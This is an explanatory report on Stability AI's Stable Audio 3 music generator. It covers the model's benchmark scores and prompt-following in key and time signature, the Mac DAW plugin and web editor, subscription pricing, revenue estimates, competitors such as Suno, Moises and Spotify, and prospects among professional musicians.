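*TTM-Bench* (Adorni, Papandrea and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 music generators, including Stable Audio 3 through its API. Each system generated 2,000 clips from written descriptions of 100 commercially released tracks. The benchmark measured how closely the clips matched the descriptions and the original tracks' genre, tempo and tone colour. Stable Audio 3 scored 0.631, negligibly below Google's Lyria 3 and Stable Audio 2.5, which both scored 0.634. None of the nine open-weight models scored above 0.55. The test did not include the downloadable versions of Stable Audio 3.

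This supports the developers' own finding that version 3 is no better than version 2.5 at matching a prompt. Ordinary customers also get little benefit from the model's speed. A 30-second clip took 9.8 seconds to arrive, compared with 5.6 seconds for Stable Audio 2.5. These times include sending the request, waiting in a queue and downloading the result, which can take longer than generating the clip. Each clip cost 26 cents, against 4 cents for Lyria 3.

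*MusicLayout* (2026) tested the medium model on three collections of music. The model had the highest CLAP scores of the systems compared, between 0.352 and 0.378. But it was slightly worse than ACE-Step 1.5 at matching when the reference recordings changed sections, such as from a verse to a chorus. ACE-Step plans a piece with a language model before generating the sound, which may help with structure.

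Stable Audio 3 is weaker at following precise musical instructions. Wang (2026), in *Beyond Prompted Agreement*, asked the medium model for music in particular keys, and software detected the right key in 67.4 percent of the clips. Without the instruction, the same keys appeared in 2.9 percent. The model clearly responds to a request for a key such as D minor, but a musician would have to discard about one clip in three.

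Wang found that asking for 4/4 time made the model less likely to produce it. When the prompt did not mention a time signature, 96.9 percent of the clips had four beats in a bar, as most popular music does. When Wang added "4/4 time signature", this fell to 56.3 percent, and many of the clips changed to three beats. A plausible reason is that people describing music tend to mention its time signature only when it is unusual, so any mention may steer the model away from 4/4.

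In a separate check, the software that counted the beats agreed with experts on only about three-quarters of the clips. But the fall of 40 percentage points is large, and a small listening test found a change in the same direction. Asking for "3/4 time signature" did raise the share of clips with three beats per bar, from 1.6 to 48.4 percent.

Wang also tried other wordings on a smaller set of prompts. With "four beats per bar", the share of clips with four beats rose to more than 80 percent, but "three beats per bar" produced no clips with three. A musician who wants a waltz is therefore better off asking for 3/4 and expecting several attempts, while one who wants four beats will do best not to mention the time signature.

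## The music software, its customers and its competitors

On 18 August 2026, Stability AI released two products based on Stable Audio 3. One is a plugin that runs inside a DAW and generates music there. The other is a new version of StableAudio.com, where users can also edit and mix the results. Stability AI's *Sharing a new way to work with Stable Audio* describes both as an early beta, an unfinished version that the company expects to keep changing.

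### A session with the two tools

Suppose a composer is writing music for a car advertisement at 100 beats per minute in Logic Pro, Apple's DAW, and wants a bass line to go with her drum track. She loads the plugin on an instrument track, where she would normally load a synthesiser, types "warm synth bass, D minor" and asks for 19 seconds, or about eight bars. The plugin reads the tempo from her project, so the bass should line up with the drums. If the plugin generated the bass at 120 beats per minute instead, eight bars would last 16 seconds and she would have to stretch them by a fifth.

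She can generate several takes, which the plugin keeps in a playlist, and drag the best one onto the timeline. She can then cut it and add effects as she would with any other recording.

At launch the plugin accepted only written prompts, so it could match her tempo but not respond to her drums or melody. She also has to name the key herself. In Wang's tests, only about two-thirds of the medium model's clips were in the right key, so she may well need more than one take.

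The website is better suited to starting a piece from scratch. Stability AI's *How to use Stable Audio* describes two modes. Full Mix sends the prompt to the model unchanged and returns one finished track. Multi-Track sends the prompt to an AI agent, which chooses the parts and generates each one separately. The company labels this mode experimental and warns that the agent's choices may drift from the prompt.

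A session holds up to four tracks, such as drums, bass, keyboard and guitar. If the bass goes wrong in bars five to eight, the composer can mark those bars and regenerate them without changing the other instruments. She can also regenerate a whole part, extend it or add a new one, which Stability says will fit with the others. Separate tracks are a practical way around Stable Audio 3's inability to pick out one instrument in a mixed recording. Full Mix returns everything on a single track, so it still has this limitation.

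A chat assistant, which Stability calls "the producer", takes instructions such as "The build starts too early. Hold it longer." Sometimes it only replies, but it can also start a new recording, which costs credits, without asking first. A passing remark that the drums are too busy could therefore cost as much as deliberately requesting a new recording.

The composer can mix her tracks for free. She can change the volume of each one, add effects, and cut, paste or reverse passages. To make room for a fifth part, she can merge two finished tracks into one, and she has an hour to undo the merge. Stability AI's *Make your first mix with Stable Audio* explains that she can then export the piece as a single file or as separate tracks. She can finish the separate tracks in Logic.

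She may need to, because the website lacks many of a DAW's features. *Stable Audio Plugin*, an article from Dubspot's music production blog, concludes that four tracks and a chat box are "a sketchbook".

### What runs where, and what is missing

| | Plugin with local models | Plugin with the large model | Website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the model runs | The user's Mac | Stability's servers | Stability's servers |
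| Uses credits | Apparently not | Yes | Yes |
| Generates from a prompt | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Replaces part of a track | No | No | Yes |
| Transforms existing audio | No | No | Yes |

Stability AI's *Stable Audio DAW Plugin Guide* lists two local models, the medium model and the small one for sound effects. The download page, as quoted by Dubspot, also offers the small music model. All three work offline, so they can be used on projects that have to stay off the internet. The large model requires a Stable Audio account.

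The plugin launched only for Macs. The guide lists Windows support, inpainting, audio-to-audio and AAX, the plugin format that Pro Tools uses, as future additions. Many professional recording studios use Pro Tools as their standard, so the lack of support is a serious gap for a product aimed at professionals. Dubspot noticed that Stability's product page listed Pro Tools as compatible, but the guide is more specific and probably right.

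Stability AI has shown little sign of progress on these points since August. Its home page still had a "Try the beta" banner in early December, and the company is not known to have released a Windows or Pro Tools version. It has, however, published prices, which Dubspot could not find in the launch materials.

### Humming and beatboxing

24matins reported in October 2026 that an upcoming update would let users hum a melody or beatbox a drum rhythm to guide the music. Stability had demonstrated something very similar with Stable Audio 2.0 more than two years earlier. MusicRadar's *Stability AI's music generator can now edit and transform your samples* describes 2024 demonstrations in which scat singing set the pitch and rhythm of a drum part and a beatboxing recording became a hip-hop beat. An earlier version of Stability AI's website also let users upload or record audio to guide a generation.

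The update could still be an improvement, depending on how it works. With the existing audio-to-audio method, a hummed tune keeps its melody at a low noise level but may still sound like humming. At a higher noise level, the tune can sound like a trumpet, but its melody may change. A tool that first worked out the notes and gave the model only those would avoid this compromise, but Stability has not described one.

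The update may only bring the 2024 feature to the plugin, but that would still let the composer hum a bass line over her own drums without leaving Logic. MusicRadar suggested in 2024 that the feature would be especially useful in a DAW or plugin, and asked Stability whether it planned one. The company would not comment on future projects.

### What it costs

Stability AI's *Stable Audio Subscription Plans and Credits* lists four monthly plans. A full mix, a new track or a replaced section costs 4 credits.

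| Plan | Price per month | Credits | Generations at 4 credits | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creator | $12 | 660 | 165 | 7.3 cents |
| Pro | $30 | 1,800 | 450 | 6.7 cents |
| Studio | $90 | 6,000 | 1,500 | 6.0 cents |
| Max | $199 | 14,000 | 3,500 | 5.7 cents |

These are the lowest possible costs, because unused monthly credits expire. New users get 50 credits free, enough for 12 full mixes.

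A Multi-Track session costs 6 credits however many parts it produces, while building four parts one at a time costs 16. If the composer starts a Multi-Track session, replaces four bars of bass and regenerates the guitar, she uses 14 credits, worth about 25 cents on the Creator plan. The website is much cheaper than Stability's API, where Adorni and colleagues paid 26 cents for each 30-second clip.

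These prices are close to those of Suno, the most prominent song generator. Suno's paid plans cost roughly $10 and $30 a month, according to *Udio credits align consumption and costs* by the investment research firm Sacra. Stability therefore doesn't charge individual musicians much extra for licensed training data.

Stability may also have trouble getting plugin users to pay, as it did with Stable Diffusion users. The plugin includes the medium model, and generating music locally does not appear to use credits. In Stability's listening test, the medium model's two-minute tracks did about as well as the large model's. A composer with a recent Mac may need a subscription only for the website's editing tools.

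### Reviews

Dubspot based its August article on Stability's published material, without installing the plugin. No independent hands-on test is known, so it is uncertain how well the tempo matching works or how long the plugin takes to generate a track.

In May, Dubspot reported that producers liked Stable Audio 3 for ambient music, loops and sound effects, including foley, the everyday sounds such as footsteps that film-makers add after shooting. It found song structure weaker than in competing products, and drum and bass competent but predictable. A recurring complaint was that the music could "feel correct without feeling interesting".

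Dubspot also found that the same prompt often produced nearly identical melodies with slightly different decoration. That would make the playlist of takes less useful, because a composer who dislikes the first bass line may get four more versions of it and have to rewrite the prompt.

Professionals may value customisation more. Users can fine-tune the small and medium models with LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. A game studio, for example, could adapt a model to its library of monster sounds and generate new ones in the same style. Fine-tuning requires more technical skill than using the plugin, but competitors that keep their models on their own servers can't offer the same freedom.

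### How much money Stability makes

Stability has not published the number of Stable Audio subscribers or plugin users.

Sacra estimates the company's total revenue at $1.5 million in 2022, $8 million in 2023 and $50 million in 2024. The 2024 figure is close to the British company's reported turnover of about $56 million, and growth from $8 million would support Akkaraju's 2024 claim of triple-digit growth. But Sacra also puts revenue at under $5 million a quarter, or less than $20 million a year. The quarterly figure matches press reports about early 2024, so it is probably out of date. If revenue was $5 million in the first quarter and $50 million for the whole year, the other three quarters averaged $15 million each.

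That would be a remarkable recovery, but Sacra does not explain on its page how it estimated the $50 million. It attributes the revenue mainly to image models, through the API and company licences. The music software did not exist yet, so even if the estimate is right, it is not evidence of demand for that software.

There is no reliable public figure for 2025 or 2026. According to Endole, the British company had until 30 September 2026 to file its accounts for 2025. Even those accounts would cover a period ending eight months before the plugin came out.

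At its music subscription prices, Stability would need about 156,000 subscribers on the Pro plan or 389,000 on the Creator plan to bring in $56 million a year.

### The competitors

| | Vocals | Training data | Where users edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Audio 3 | None | Licensed music library and Creative Commons recordings | Mac plugin and website |
| Suno | Sings whole songs | Early models used music without permission; v6 uses licensed music | Suno's website |
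| Moises Studio | Transforms recorded vocals | Licensed data | Inside Fender's DAW, among others |
| Spotify's planned remix tool | Reworks existing songs | Unknown; users may remix only songs by artists who opt in | Unknown |

Suno is far ahead in customers, with more than 2 million paying subscribers. Stereogum's *$5.4B AI Music Company Suno Announces Indie Incubator* (2026) puts its valuation at $5.4 billion. That is about 35 times the last estimate of Stability's value, although that estimate dates from the 2024 rescue. Suno makes complete songs with lyrics, and its browser-based Studio also offers editing. For example, Suno's *Mixing in Studio* explains how to make the vocals louder or softer than the instruments.

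McEvoy notes that Suno has admitted training its early models on vast amounts of music from the internet without permission. This gave Stability an advantage with cautious customers. Suno's licensed v6 model has reduced that advantage, but some remains because Universal and Sony were still suing Suno in July.

Udio also makes songs with vocals, and both Universal and Warner have licensed music to it. ElevenLabs, best known for synthetic voices, makes songs too. ElevenLabs and Suno, like Stability, have experienced people from the music industry. ElevenLabs hired a former employee of the music publisher Kobalt in January 2026 to work on its music business, according to Music Business Worldwide. Suno hired the former head of Merlin, which negotiates for independent labels.

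Google competes mainly on price and reach. Its Lyria 3 matched Stable Audio 3 in the benchmark by Adorni and colleagues, and it costs 4 cents a clip, less than a sixth of Stability's API price. Adobe added music generation to Firefly, its collection of AI tools, two days after Stability launched the plugin (Adobe, 2026). Firefly also generates speech and sound effects. Many video editors already pay for Adobe's software, so one who needs 30 seconds of quiet piano under an interview may not look for another tool.

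Moises is the closest competitor to Stability's plugin. Sound On Sound, a recording magazine, reports that version 8.1 of Fender Studio Pro has Moises Studio built in. Moises Studio can separate a finished recording into vocals and instruments, transform a voice and create backing parts to fit the user's music. For example, a singer who has recorded a verse could ask for a guitar part to go with it. Stability's plugin could not do this at launch because it could not use existing audio.

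### Julian Parker and Spotify

Julian Parker, one of Stability's main audio researchers, announced on 22 May 2026 that he had left to join Spotify. Music Business Worldwide's *Stability AI’s Julian Parker, a key researcher behind Stable Audio* reports that he had waited to announce the move until Stable Audio 3 was publicly released two days earlier.

In a little over two years at Stability, Parker worked on every main audio model from Stable Audio 2.0 onwards and was the first-named author of the paper on SAME, the company's autoencoder. His departure is a real loss, but a smaller one than the resignations from the image team in March 2024. How much the audio team depended on him will be clearer when it releases its next major model. He thanked six audio colleagues by name, including Zach Evans, the first-named author of the Stable Audio 3 paper, and wrote that he would be "rooting for the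 team".

At Spotify, Parker works on what the company calls "artist-first AI". The day before he announced his move, Spotify and Universal agreed to let fans make AI covers and remixes. A fan might turn a folk song into a dance track or hear it in the style of another artist.

Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify plans Q1 2027 launch for AI covers and remixes tool* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the tool will likely cost $4 to $5 a month on top of a normal subscription. Neither the price nor the launch date is final. Spotify would pay the original artists royalties from the remixes, and each artist can decide whether to take part. Besides Universal, Spotify has signed deals with Merlin, Kobalt and the distributor Believe, but on 30 October it was still negotiating with Sony and Warner.

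This tool is for fans, so it would not compete directly with a plugin for composers. But Warner's chief executive has said he expects partners including Stability to offer fan remixing as well. Spotify had 293 million paying subscribers in early 2026. If one in a hundred bought the tool at $4 a month, it would bring in about $140 million a year before royalties, two and a half times the British company's 2024 turnover. Stability has no comparable audience, so for remixing it would probably do better to supply technology to a service that has one.

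### Will professionals pay?

Composers who write for advertising often have to promise clients that nobody else has a claim to the music, and they may worry about making that promise if they use a generator trained on music without permission. Stability AI's *Stable Audio 3.0 Prompt Guide* tells users that they own what they generate and may sell it. According to Dubspot, the Enterprise licence for larger companies also includes legal indemnification, a promise to cover certain costs if someone sues. A large advertising agency could value that protection more than a small improvement in the music.

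The price is also low for anyone who earns money from music. If a composer charges $60 an hour, a $30 monthly subscription pays for itself once it saves her half an hour a month. Even if she dislikes most of the results, one usable bass line or door slam may be enough.

Company licences look more promising than individual subscriptions. A hundred companies paying $100,000 a year would bring in $10 million, as much as about 28,000 Pro subscribers. Stability already works with the advertising group WPP and the game publisher Electronic Arts. Advertising and games both need a lot of instrumental music and sound effects, and a film or game studio is less likely to mind that the software cannot generate singing.

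The case against Stability is that licensed data is becoming common while its product remains incomplete. Suno, Udio and Moises can all now cite licensed training music, and Moises is available inside a DAW. Adobe and Google can include music in subscriptions that people buy for other reasons, so they don't need to profit from the music itself. Stability's own free models compete with its paid ones. Individual composers have less reason to pay extra for legal safety if every serious competitor offers some version of it.

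Many musicians also dislike AI music tools in general. Stereogum reports that Suno's incubator for independent artists requires them to promote the company and never criticise it. That rule suggests Suno is unpopular with musicians. Stability has behaved better with music than Suno did, but licensing will not win over people who object to machines writing songs.

There is probably a business in selling instrumental music and sound effects to companies that need clear rights. No public evidence yet shows that many individual musicians will pay Stability for its tools.

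### Akkaraju's prediction

Cheng reported on 29 September 2026 that Akkaraju expected Stability's tools to be essential to making all music within one year. Taken literally, this forecast will almost certainly be wrong. The pop star Olivia Rodrigo said in an interview published in October that she would never use AI in her music, and called this a "hard line". She is signed to Universal, one of Stability's new shareholders.

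He may have meant that most professionals would use the tools regularly. That is possible in principle, because software can spread quickly once it works in the programs people already have. But Stability would first have to support Windows and Pro Tools, and by early December, two of the twelve months had passed and it supported neither. It would then have to persuade musicians that its tools offer something they cannot get from Suno, Moises or a human bass player.

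A weaker prediction, that most producers will use some kind of AI by September 2027, is much easier to believe. AI can save them time by separating a voice from a recording or cleaning up background noise, without composing anything. Stability would not necessarily benefit, though. Owners of Fender Studio Pro, for example, already have Moises in the software they use every day.
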